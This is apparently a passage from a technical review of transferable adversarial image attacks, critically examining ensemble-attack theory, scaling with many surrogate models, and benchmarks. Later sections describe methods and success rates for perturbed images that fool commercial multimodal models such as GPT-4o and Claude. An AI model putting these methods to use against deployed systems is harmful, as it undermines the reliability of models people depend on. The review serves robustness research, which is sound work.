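The experiments support the method better than the theory does. To treat flatness and distance separately, the paper assumes that models with sharper losses do not tend to have more distant optima. Suppose one model has a curvature and distance of 1, and another has a curvature and distance of 3. Curvature times squared distance averages 14, but the average curvature times the average squared distance is only 10, so the claimed upper limit fails here.

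The theorem that links distance to gradients sets an upper limit on the average squared distance to the optima, equal to a negative multiple of the summed dot products between the surrogates' gradients. A squared distance cannot be negative, so the theorem can hold only where the gradients oppose each other on balance, as they do at a point where they cancel out. The average cosines measured in the paper were slightly positive, so the theorem probably does not describe the images that the attack produces.

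### Is flatness the right target?

Later work has questioned how attackers should measure flatness. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two measures taken within a distance ξ of the adversarial example: the largest rise in the attacker's loss, and ξ times the length of the longest gradient. They argued that an attack using only the second can settle in a small flat area surrounded by steep ones, which they called deceptive flatness. In their tests with single surrogates, an attack combining both measures transferred better than six earlier attacks on ImageNet photographs, and it also did better on a commercial service run by Baidu.

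The improvement may come from a better search of the neighbourhood rather than a better definition of flatness. Within a ball of radius ξ, the loss cannot rise by more than ξ times the length of the longest gradient, so an example that is truly flat by the gradient measure is also flat by the other measure. The steep areas must therefore lie beyond ξ, or the attack must have missed them because it samples only a few nearby points.

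Flatness also depends on the scale of a network's outputs. Dividing a network's logits by ten flattens its cross-entropy around an image it misclassifies but changes none of its labels, so the same images fool it. Flatness on a surrogate can be a useful sign that an attack has not overfitted, but it cannot by itself determine which images transfer.

### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into a formal theory. They imagined a large population of trained models that supplies both the surrogates and the target. For an image x with correct label y, they defined two averages of the loss:

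- L_P(x) is the average loss over the whole population.
- L_E(x) is the average loss over the N surrogates.

An untargeted attacker wants L_P to be high but can compute only L_E. Let x* be the image with the highest L_P within the perturbation budget. The transferability error of any other image x is how far it falls short:

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x)

If the best possible image has an average loss of 5 and the attacker's image has 3.5, the error is 1.5. The error is zero only when the attacker's image is as good as the best one.

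For an attack that maximises L_E, the error is at most twice the largest gap between L_E and L_P. The attacker chose x over x*, so x must do at least as well as x* on the surrogates. If x* does better on the population, then L_E must be too high for x, too low for x*, or both. Learning theory has a nearly identical result for a network's errors on new data.

Under this definition, an attack could have a transferability error of zero even if almost nothing transferred. If every model had weaknesses that the others didn't share, even the best image would fool few of them, and L_P(x*) would be low. The theory addresses how well an ensemble attack finds shared weaknesses, but not why models share them. Aligned boundaries or shared features could still explain that.

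### Vulnerability and diversity

For two classes with labels +1 and −1, and with the squared error (f − y)² as the loss, Yao and colleagues split the error as follows:

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (f̄ − y)² − Var(f)

Here f̄ is the population's average output for the image and Var(f) is the variance of those outputs. They called (f̄ − y)² the vulnerability and Var(f) the diversity, and advised attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

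The formula is an identity, because the average squared distance of any set of numbers from y equals the squared distance of their mean from y plus their variance. Experiments can measure its terms, but no result could contradict it.

The advice to pick more varied surrogates also does not follow from the formula. The variance in the formula depends on the population and the image, so picking more varied surrogates changes it only by leading the attack to a different image. A matching formula exists for the surrogates alone, but there disagreement raises the loss on the surrogates, which is not the attacker's real aim.

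When disagreement between models raises the average loss, the image does not necessarily fool more of them. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a model is wrong when its output is negative. If two models both output −0.5, both are wrong, the variance is zero and the average loss is 2.25. If they output −2 and +1, the mean is still −0.5, but the variance is 2.25 and the average loss is 4.5. The transferability error is lower in the second case, although the image fools one model instead of two.

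The conflict is sharper if outputs must lie between −1 and +1, because the average loss then reaches its maximum of 4 only when every model outputs −1, which leaves no diversity. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that attackers cannot maximise both terms at once.

They also proved a version for several classes, which connects the theory to the combination rules of 2017. In this version, the average of the surrogates' cross-entropies equals the cross-entropy of their averaged logits plus a measure of disagreement. In the earlier untargeted example, with correct-label probabilities of 0.1 for three networks and 0.99 for the fourth, the average loss is 1.73, of which 0.97 is the loss of the averaged logits and 0.76 is disagreement. An untargeted attack on averaged losses therefore gains from disagreement, unlike one on averaged logits. Since averaged logits had transferred better in 2017, rewarding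 disagreement probably doesn't help attackers.

### A bound with three recommendations

The main theorem limits the transferability error without using the split. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

TE(x) ≤ 4R + β · √( (18γ/N) · ln(2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ) )

where β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). The remaining quantities lead to three recommendations:

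- **Use more surrogates.** N appears in the denominator, and R usually shrinks as N grows.
- **Use less dependent surrogates.** H measures how far the surrogates are from being independent draws. It is 1 if they are independent and larger otherwise.
- **Use simpler surrogates if the attack is overfitting.** R measures how easily an image can be tailored to particular surrogates. To compute it, split the surrogates into two groups at random and look for an image with a high loss on one group and a low loss on the other. R is large if such an image exists for most splits.

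For fully connected networks with l layers, R is at most (√(2l · ln 2) + 1) · BT/√N. B is the greatest length of an input, and T is the product of the largest weight norm in each layer. A weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, so smaller weights give a smaller limit.

Using H is a real advance over copying learning theory directly, because learning theory usually assumes independent data. Surrogates are rarely independent, since most public networks have learned from the same photographs. In a simplified example in the paper, part of the ensemble is constrained and the rest varies freely. The bound then shrinks to zero only if the constrained part becomes a smaller and smaller share of the ensemble. The theorem excludes extreme dependence, so it does not cover ghost networks made from one base network, which share its weights, although they work in practice.

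The bound is too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. Transferability error can never exceed β, but at 95% confidence the square-root term alone is larger than β unless the ensemble has more than 91 surrogates. This is true even if the surrogates are independent and α takes its most favourable value. The other term can be far larger. In a ten-layer network whose weights have a norm of 10 in each layer, T is ten billion.

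The three recommendations are thus based on whether the bound tightens or loosens, but a tighter bound on the error does not show that the error itself has fallen. Yao and colleagues make the same point about an earlier bound, noting that a looser bound need not mean a larger value.

### Fifty-four small models

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small models on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The models covered every combination of:

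- six designs, namely fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers;
- three ways of transforming the training images;
- three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

The target was a ResNet-18 trained separately on each dataset. The researchers used a momentum attack and recorded its success rate on the target, along with the loss and the variance of the predictions.

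Over 20 steps, the success rate and the loss rose together on all three datasets. The variance was about a tenth of the loss, so vulnerability accounted for nearly all of the change. The variance also followed no consistent pattern across datasets. It rose and then fell on the two greyscale datasets. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for fully connected networks, while for convolutional networks it fell under weak weight decay and rose under strong weight decay.

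In another test, the researchers gradually enlarged the ensemble to as many as 18 models, and the success rate rose on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the diversity term sometimes fell as the attack improved, and it was about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability. So the experiment is consistent with the advice to use more surrogates, but it gives little reason to think that diversity, as the theory defines it, matters much.

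Even the benefit of using more models is uncertain here, because the researchers added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards, and the target was convolutional. The ensemble became more similar to the target as it grew, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of similarity.

The advice about simplicity has mixed support. When the researchers capped the size of the weights, the attack was strongest at a middle value. The classifiers' average accuracy under attack was 80.5% with a loose cap of 5, 77.9% with a cap of 1 and 92.1% with a cap of 0.1, so very simple surrogates produced much weaker attacks than complex ones.

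On ImageNet, they fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that also shrank the models' weights. A momentum attack on these surrogates then fooled ResNet-50 on 68.9% of images, up from 66.0%, and ViT-B/16 on 39.0%, up from 37.3%. These gains are small, and the new loss may have helped for a reason other than smaller weights, but the results agree with Wu and colleagues' finding about smaller surrogates.

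### Resemblance without matching boundaries

The main theorem assumes that the surrogates and the target share one parameter space. In practice, this means they must have the same architecture, so the theorem does not cover a ResNet surrogate and a VGG target. An extension in the paper's appendix replaces the parameter space with a population of models, such as all those with a low error rate. This allows different architectures, but the surrogates and the target must still come from the same population.

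Under this assumption, an ensemble attack can work even if the models' decision boundaries do not coincide. Suppose an attacker fixes a direction in advance and moves an image along it until the image has crossed the boundaries of all N surrogates. If the target is another random draw from the same population, each of the N + 1 models is equally likely to have the farthest boundary, so the target's boundary lies beyond the image with probability 1/(N + 1). Four surrogates would give a success rate of 80%, and nine would give 90%, even if the boundaries varied widely in distance.

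This calculation assumes that no model returns to the correct label farther along the line. Real attacks also do worse because they choose a direction to suit the surrogates and can overfit to them. The farthest boundary may also lie outside the perturbation budget. Alignment helps with this last problem because an image that crosses one of several closely spaced boundaries has nearly crossed them all. On this account, alignment reduces the distortion an ensemble attack needs, but the attack depends on the surrogates being a fair sample of the models it will be used against.

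An attacker's surrogates are usually whatever public networks are available, while the target may use a defence or design that none of them has. The bound does not apply to such a target, however many surrogates the attacker adds. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the plain ensemble attack fooled held-out ordinary networks on 62.8% of images but defended ones on only 22.4%, even though it used an extra surrogate against the defended networks.

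### Which surrogates to combine

Yao and colleagues noticed that researchers disagree about whether surrogate models should be diverse. Li and colleagues increased diversity by making ghost networks, while Xiong and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between surrogates' gradients. Both approaches improved transfer.

Much of the conflict comes from using one word for both the variety of the surrogates, which is settled before the attack begins, and the agreement of their gradients at the finished image, which depends on the image the attack finds. An attacker can choose surrogates whose gradients differ at the original photograph and then search for an altered version where they agree. Training likewise works best with varied data and a solution that fits all of it.

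Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the first half of this advice to object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture, in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They designed patterns for the surface of a car to hide it from detectors in a driving simulator, and chose their surrogates by gradient cosine. They started with the pair of detectors that had the lowest cosine, then repeatedly added the detector whose highest cosine with any already chosen was lowest.

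Patterns built on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than patterns built on pairs of dissimilar detectors. Adding a third and then a fourth surrogate improved transfer each time, but a fifth added very little because, according to the researchers, the other four already covered its gradients. They also warned that very different gradients can conflict, so the lowest cosine similarity is not always best.

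When the attack used a single surrogate, similarity to the targets helped. Patterns built on a transformer-based detector, whose gradients were closer to those of the convolutional targets, fooled them more often than patterns built on the convolutional YOLOv3 did. A good surrogate therefore seems to resemble the likely targets but not the other surrogates. The study compared only a few combinations, and they differed in design as well as in cosine similarity, so the cosine similarity may only reflect the differences in design. It would also be a less useful guide for the ImageNet classifiers of 2016, whose gradients were all nearly perpendicular.

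## 2024 to 2026: attacks built on dozens of models

If surrogates play the part of training data, attackers should gain from using many more of them. Most earlier ensemble attacks had used fewer than ten. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64, and last revised their results in June 2025. (Their lead author, Chuan Liu, is not the Yanpei Liu of the 2016 paper.)

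### From 1 surrogate to 64

Their surrogates were public ImageNet networks from 26 families of designs. Of the 64, 53 were convolutional and 11 were transformers or hybrids of the two. The seven target models included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Take 100 photographs from the dataset of the NIPS 2017 competition, and one of five target labels: cat, car, ship, deer or bird.
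2. Pick T surrogates at random, with T doubling from 1 to 64.
3. Run a targeted attack for 40 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255.
4. Record how often each target model gives the target label, and its average cross-entropy for that label.

The attack combines the Common Weakness method with random changes to the image's frequencies. Before computing a gradient, it splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, rescales them at random and reassembles the image. In a comparison on three target models, with "car" and "ship" as target labels, this step raised the success rate by 6 to 26 percentage points over a version with momentum alone. The rates were then 58% to 65% on ConvNeXt and Swin v2, and 77% to 79% on ResNeXt-50.

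In 2016, an attack using four surrogates produced the target label on 24% of images for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The newer attack succeeded far more often with smaller changes to the images (an RMSD of at most 8, compared with about 30). Its success rates were highest on ResNeXt-50, which is closely related to the ResNets. Seven of the surrogates were ordinary or wide ResNets, so ResNeXt-50 resembled the surrogates more than the other targets did.

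### What a doubling adds

Chuan Liu and colleagues summarised the results with the formula

success rate = α log T + C

Since log 1 is 0, C is the success rate with a single surrogate. If the logarithm has base 2, α is the gain from each doubling, so going from 1 surrogate to 2 adds as much as going from 32 to 64. The researchers claimed an improvement of over 30% on ordinary classifiers. If that means 30 percentage points between 1 and 64 surrogates, each of the six doublings adds 5 points, and a 65th surrogate would add about 0.1 points.

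The line has to level off because no success rate can exceed 100%. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time with 64 surrogates and gains 5 points per doubling would reach 100% at 16,384 surrogates. If each image needs some minimum number of surrogates before the attack works, a straight line means that each doubling makes the attack work on the same number of new images, which cannot continue once few remain.

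In untargeted attacks, the success rate soon reached this ceiling of 100% and the trend disappeared, so the researchers cut the budget to 2 out of 255. The success rate then rose along a roughly straight line on three target models.

The published fitting errors mean that the line is typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points. With 100 images, chance alone produces a standard error of up to 5 points, so the line fits about as well as such data allow, though the same noise could hide a gentle curve. The researchers found that results varied widely for small T, depending on which surrogates they picked.

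They reported that α depended on the target model's architecture and was the same for models that shared an architecture. The "law" therefore describes particular targets, since an attacker cannot predict α for a network whose architecture is unknown.

### More models, and more kinds of model

A larger random ensemble is also more varied. Because 11 of the 64 networks are transformers or hybrids, the chance of including at least one is 17% with a single random surrogate, 54% with 4 and 97% with 16. Some of the rising success against a Swin transformer may therefore come from the growing chance that the ensemble includes a similar network. The experiment did not test increasing the number of surrogates while keeping the mix of designs fixed.

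Adding surrogates also increases computation, because the attack computes gradients on every surrogate at every step. With 64 surrogates, it needs at least 2,560 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for one. The extra computation is unlikely to be the main cause of the better transfer, because running more steps on a fixed ensemble had made an earlier momentum attack transfer less well.

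On a smaller scale, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) also reported that adding surrogates improved every ensemble attack it compared. It used mixtures of up to eight convolutional networks and transformers and averaged the results over 17 target models.

### Gradient conflict

Plain averaging did not follow the straight line. Chuan Liu and colleagues ran the momentum attack for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 surrogates and found that the length of the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They called this gradient conflict and conjectured that ordinary networks' gradients point in nearly random directions and cancel when averaged.

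Random directions explain only part of the effect. If T gradients are equally long and perpendicular, their average is 1/√T times as long as each one. For 30 surrogates, the average is 18% as long, which is still well above zero. A shorter gradient also doesn't slow this attack directly, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

The attack can stall only if changes to the image that lower some surrogates' losses raise others'. If moving the image in some direction lowers one surrogate's loss and raises another's by the same amount, the average loss stays the same, so the attack doesn't move the image either way along that direction, even if it has fooled neither surrogate. With dozens of surrogates, the image may reach a point where many such opposing effects cancel out.

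The fading did not occur with SVRE, which corrects for differences between surrogates, or with the Common Weakness Attack, which favours images where the surrogates' gradients agree. With "cat" as the target label, only methods of this kind produced the linear trend. Plain averaging's success rate also kept rising as the researchers added surrogates, though less than that of the other methods, so their description of it as "complete optimization stagnation" is too strong.

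### The theory and the measured curve

The paper also offers a theorem about large ensembles. Let x* be the image with the lowest average loss for the target label over all possible models, and x̂ the image with the lowest average loss over T surrogates. The argument runs as follows:

1. At x*, the average gradient over all models is zero.
2. The average over T randomly drawn surrogates misses zero by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T.
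3. The distance between x̂ and x* shrinks at the same rate.
4. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the extra loss at x̂ shrinks like 1/T.
5. With cross-entropy, each of the D pixel values contributes 1/(2T) on average, for a total of D/(2T).

For an image with 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, the predicted extra loss, D/(2T), is 1,176. The measured losses were between about 0 and 10. Getting the prediction below 1 would take more than 75,000 surrogates, so the formula is of no practical use for this experiment.

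Its last step also fails when all the models are identical. In that case x̂ equals x* and the extra loss is zero, but the formula still gives 1,176. The step relies on a statistical identity that holds when someone fits a probability model to data drawn from that same model. Here the random draws are networks, so the identity need not hold. The first step ignores the perturbation budget, and an image that uses up its budget can be the best one allowed without having a zero gradient.

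Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledged that public networks trained on ImageNet are not independent draws. They asked readers to treat the theorem as a sign of convergence that is not directly related to their measurements.

The measured curve also differs in shape from the theoretical one. If the extra loss shrank like 1/T for T surrogates, going from one surrogate to two would remove half of the initial extra loss, and going from 32 to 64 would remove only a sixty-fourth. The researchers instead fitted straight lines to the loss against the logarithm of the number of surrogates, which means each doubling removes the same amount.

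They nonetheless described the loss as falling exponentially with the number of surrogates, which is a third shape. In an exponential fall, each added surrogate multiplies the loss by the same factor. They plotted a logarithmic fall, in which each doubling of the number of surrogates lowers the loss by the same amount. If the loss is 8 with one surrogate and 2 with 64, a straight line on the logarithmic axis gives 5 at eight surrogates, while an exponential curve gives about 6.9. In the long run, a logarithmic fall is much less favourable to the attacker than an exponential one. The line must eventually bend, since cross-entropy cannot go below zero.

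They considered their result "much tighter" than the bounds in earlier theory, including that of Yao and colleagues. But their result is a line fitted to seven target models. It describes what happened on those models and doesn't limit what can happen under stated assumptions, as a bound would.

### Ensemble attacks under one protocol

Attackers with only a few surrogates may gain little from the more elaborate methods. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than one hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. For untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 images, ten steps and a budget of 16 out of 255. The ensemble attacks used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates.

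These are averages of the published success rates:

| Ensemble attack | The four convolutional surrogates | Four unseen transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AdaEA (adjusts each surrogate's weight) | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| SVRE | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| SMER (learns the weights by trial and error) | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Common Weakness Attack | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
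| MBA (samples variants of a fine-tuned network) | 98.9% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

The high rates on convolutional networks are weak evidence of transfer, because the attacker had those networks' parameters. On the transformers, AdaEA, SVRE and SMER were within a percentage point of plain averaging, and the Common Weakness Attack was almost 15 points worse. Across all 13 models, only AdaEA beat plain averaging, by 67.1% to 66.8%. Wang and colleagues' own figures therefore do not support their conclusion that equal weighting is "suboptimal" and that these four methods outperform it.

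The result for the Common Weakness Attack also conflicts with its designers' experiments, where it clearly beat averaged logits. Those experiments included two adversarially trained surrogates, which this benchmark lacked. The attack fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, so the benchmark's settings may not have suited it. The benchmark also gave every method ten steps rather than the same amount of computation.

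The benchmark and the results on gradient conflict suggest that methods for reconciling surrogates matter more with dozens of networks than with four. This is uncertain because the 64-model study measured mainly targeted attacks with four times as many steps.

The best result in the table came from sampling many variants of a network, which agrees with the earlier success of ghost networks. But ghost networks did poorly in this benchmark, with a success rate of 24.7% on the transformers. The benchmark lists four surrogates for them too, but they fooled Inception v3 only 51.6% of the time, which suggests that the ghosts came from ResNet-50 alone.

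Adding surrogates is only one way to improve transfer. Using the four networks instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the momentum attack's average success on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. An attack called OPS reached 94.8% using ResNet-50 alone. It averages gradients over many random transformations and small random perturbations, so it also attacks many versions of a model. The benchmark did not combine OPS with an ensemble.

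Targeted attacks from one surrogate have improved even more since 2016, when other networks gave the target label to at most 4% of images. The benchmark's targeted tests allowed 300 steps. In these tests, one attack searched for good combinations of image transformations using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and a Swin transformer gave the target label to 84.3% of the resulting images. The same attack succeeded on 0.2% of images against an adversarially trained network.

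### Defended models

Chuan Liu and colleagues used their 64 ordinary surrogates against six defences. Two were adversarially trained networks, one of them from the ensemble adversarial training of 2017. The other four cleaned the image first:

- the denoiser that won the 2017 competition;
- a reduction in the number of brightness levels;
- JPEG compression;
- DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

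Success rose along roughly straight lines on all of them. The reported gains were more than 70 for the denoiser, 30 for DiffPure and 20 for the adversarially trained networks, apparently in percentage points. These gains are substantial given that none of the surrogates had any defence. In the 2017 tests of momentum, targeted attacks on networks with ensemble adversarial training succeeded less than 1% of the time, even with a budget of 48.

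The researchers concluded that adding surrogates can break adversarial training, which goes beyond their evidence. Both adversarially trained networks they tested were trained on one-step examples, a method already known to give little protection against stronger attacks. The researchers did not test networks trained on iterated attacks.

Benchmark figures for such defences also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues reported that plain averaging over four surrogates succeeded 43.4% of the time against an adversarially trained network. But an iterated attack from ResNet-50 scored 39.7% on the same network, even though it fooled the transformer ViT only 7.5% of the time. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so most of the 43.4% probably consists of errors the network would make without an attack.

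### Multimodal models in 2024

Multimodal models accept images as well as text and answer in words. Chuan Liu and colleagues first tried the images they had made using classifiers on three small open multimodal models. The attacks succeeded more often as the number of surrogates grew, as they had against classifiers, but the rate of increase differed widely between models.

They then replaced the classifiers with 12 versions of CLIP, a network that learns from captioned pictures. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The attack altered a photograph so that its embedding resembled that of a picture of the target, instead of raising the probability of a label. They asked commercial models to describe the altered photographs and used GPT-4 to check whether each description mentioned the target.

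These are the rates for three commercial models of 2024 at a budget of 16 out of 255:

| Model | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 52% | 91% | 89% | 97% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 42% | 79% | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 50% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 78% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five labels. At a budget of 8, GPT-4o's average was 47%. "Car" was the hardest label for all nine models tested, at both budgets, so the results are not explained by the researchers' suggestion that models see some targets, such as deer, less often in training.

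The scoring was also lenient, since a description counted as a success if it mentioned the target at all. Success rates at a budget of 8 were about 10 points lower under a stricter rule that rejected an image if the model also remarked on noise or poor quality.

As the ensemble grew, the perturbations looked more like the target. At a budget of 64, far beyond the usual limit, they showed fur for cats, antlers for deer and cargo for ships. The researchers judged this by eye, but it fits the idea that an image which fools many networks must draw on features they share. At large budgets, the altered image may therefore contain some of the target's features, so a model that classifies it as the target is not entirely wrong.

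### Commercial models in 2026

Attacks with far fewer surrogates now work on much newer models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, first posted their attack in February 2026 and had added results on newer models by October. They used 100 pairs of source and target pictures, a budget of 16 and 300 steps:

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
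|---|---|---|---|
| Common Weakness with frequency changes | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP surrogates | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

The first row shows the same kind of attack that Chuan Liu's group used with 12 CLIP surrogates in 2024. The low rates may be due to newer models, different surrogates or harder targets, since the attack here had to imitate a whole picture instead of inserting a cat or a ship.

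M-Attack compares random crops of the altered image with crops of the target picture. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues found that its gradients at successive steps were nearly perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily, partly because transformers divide an image along a fixed grid, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Their new version averages the gradients of ten crops per step, which reinforces the components they share, as averaging over surrogates does. This averaging and milder changes to the target picture together raised the cosine between successive gradients to about 0.2.

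The two extra surrogates were of a different kind from the CLIP encoders, so their benefit of 13 or 14 points on the OpenAI models reflects variety as well as number. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the full attack on GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in the main experiment but 68% in a test of its components. The success rate also depends on how success is measured. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the four-surrogate attack scored 97% when a language model judged the results, but Claude's description contained every keyword for the target picture only 48% of the time. With a budget of 4, every transfer attack was weak against the two OpenAI models.

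In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues) reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models with just three CLIP surrogates. The rates included 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. With the same three surrogates, M-Attack averaged 36.2% and another recent attack 44.0%, so the improvement came from the method alone.

Their attack, O-Attack, matches the target in several of CLIP's late layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the last one. It also switches off random parts of each surrogate and penalises images that work much better on some surrogates than on others. These results show that better algorithms for a few surrogates can still bring large gains, although Chuan Liu's group had urged researchers to enlarge their ensembles instead of designing intricate algorithms.

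Nie and colleagues argued that attacking only the last layer ties an image to the surrogate's decision boundary, so the image transfers to models with similar boundaries but often fails on other families of models. Their argument recalls the 2016 claim that decision boundaries align. To support it, they compared the models' internal representations but did not measure the distance between their boundaries.

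## 2025 and 2026: testing whether similar models share weaknesses

If aligned boundaries explain transfer, more similar models should share more adversarial examples. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on this prediction, but they define similarity differently. Two networks can be similar in how they represent images internally, in the labels they give to ordinary images, or in where their decision boundaries lie. Only the last of these directly determines whether an adversarial example transfers.

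Two classifiers can use the same feature and label every image correctly, yet differ in how far an image must move to fool them. Suppose both classify images by their position on a line, with every image of one class at −3 and every image of the other at +3. One classifier puts its boundary at −2, and the other puts it at +2. Moving an image from −3 to −1.5 fools only the first classifier. Fooling the second takes a move of more than 5 units.

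None of these studies measured the distance between two image networks' decision boundaries, as Tramèr's group did for small models in 2017, so they test the alignment claim indirectly.

### Similar internal representations

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared internal similarity with transfer for 20 public convolutional networks. They used a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares a layer of one network with a layer of another:

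1. Pass the same images through both networks and record each layer's output.
2. For each layer, make a table of how similar its outputs are for every pair of images.
3. Centre both tables around zero, treat each as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine between the lists.

A score of 1 means the two layers represent the same images as similar and the same ones as different, even if their individual units have nothing in common. A score near 0 means their groupings of images are unrelated.

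Across whole networks, the scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 and averaged 0.45. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, both small networks for mobile devices, and the least similar pair was VGG-11 and DenseNet-201. The researchers also devised a score that compares only layers at similar depths. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and was high between models in the same family, such as VGG or ResNet.

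They then used each network as the surrogate and correlated its similarity to the other 19 with the success of 14 kinds of attack. AlexNet and the VGG and DenseNet networks showed some correlation, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. No attack's success correlated consistently with similarity across surrogates. The alternative score made no significant difference.

Network size may explain even the correlations for small networks. Similarity fell as the difference in the number of layers grew, and the published success rates rose with the size of the target. A shallow surrogate such as AlexNet could therefore show a correlation even if similarity itself had no effect on transfer.

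A decision tree seemed to do better. Klause and Bunzel trained it to predict transfer from the similarity scores and each network's layer count. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the measured rate, but for targeted white-box attacks only 3% were. The 96% figure is weak evidence that similarity predicts transfer, because a network's layer count helps to identify it. The tree could learn that one target has high rates and another low ones, then apply this to new pairs containing the same networks. Comparing it with a tree given only the layer counts would have shown how much the similarity scores added.

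The success rates are hard to believe. Attacks such as DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, supposedly transferred 92% of the time, although such small changes had seldom transferred in earlier work. A plain iterated attack with a random start reportedly succeeded 46% of the time when untargeted and 75% when targeted, although targeted attacks usually succeed less often. These figures would make more sense as the share of images that the target model still labelled correctly.

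If so, the conclusion that larger networks are more vulnerable to transfer would be backwards. The correlations would still be weak, because the researchers looked only at their absolute size. But their counterexample would instead support a link between similarity and transfer. They noted that SqueezeNet's most similar partner, MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates, which would be one of the highest on the inverted scale.

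The study gives little support to the idea that internal similarity predicts transfer, but it is also weak evidence against it. The similarity scores varied little, and CKA compares models' responses to a fixed set of images, so it gives almost no information about how the models respond when an attacker changes an image in ways that ordinary images do not vary.

### Similar predictions from equally good models

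Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attack on one model in the set also works on the others.

For linear models they proved an exact answer. A linear model's margin on an input with label y = ±1 is y(w·x), which is positive when the label is right. Suppose the attacker moves every input a distance η in the worst direction for a model with weights ŵ. The margin of any other model then falls by

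η · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ)

If the weights have length 1 and η = 2, the attack lowers every margin by 1.8 on a model whose cosine with the attacked model is 0.9, but by only 0.2 on a model whose cosine is 0.1. If the loss is e raised to minus the margin, the attack multiplies the average loss by about 6.0 for the first model and 1.2 for the second. Transfer therefore falls steadily as the angle between the models grows.

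This result concerns the angle between boundaries, not the distance between them. Hsu and colleagues pointed out that shifting a boundary sideways without turning it is unlikely to protect a model, because its weights still point in the same direction. The same linear formula failed to account for all of the transfer between ImageNet networks, whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. The result supports the prediction for linear models but cannot show whether it holds for networks with curved boundaries.

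Their experiments mostly used sparse decision trees, which have no gradients, so they measured similarity by how often two trees gave the same label. This measure is linked to transfer because two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. That is true by definition and doesn't predict transfer, since the models' labels on the attacked inputs already show whether the attack transferred.

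The experiments were more informative because they measured disagreement on unaltered data. The researchers found every allowed change that fooled the best tree and tested those changes on the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data were more accurate under attack, and the most robust trees were among those that disagreed most.

Accurate image classifiers agree on most ordinary images, so their level of agreement can explain less about how well attacks transfer between them. If two classifiers each mislabel 5% of images, they can disagree on at most 10%. The five networks of 2016, for example, agreed on all 100 original photographs, yet attacks on one often fooled the others.

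Based on their findings, Hsu and colleagues proposed that an organisation that detects an attack should switch to another equally accurate model. An attacker could respond by attacking several models at once, in an ensemble attack. They argued that this takes substantial resources and that there may be no single change that fools a varied enough set of models. They also found that switching still worked against attacks on several trees. For image networks, however, ensemble attacks have regularly found such changes since 2016.

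### Counting the attacks a group of models needs

To measure shared weaknesses directly, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many altered copies of one image an attacker needs to fool a chosen share of a group of models, then divided that number by the size of the group. In a group of 20, if one altered image fools 12 models and another fools 5 more, two images fool 85% of the group and the score is 0.1. If every model needs its own image, fooling 85% takes 17 images and the score is 0.85.

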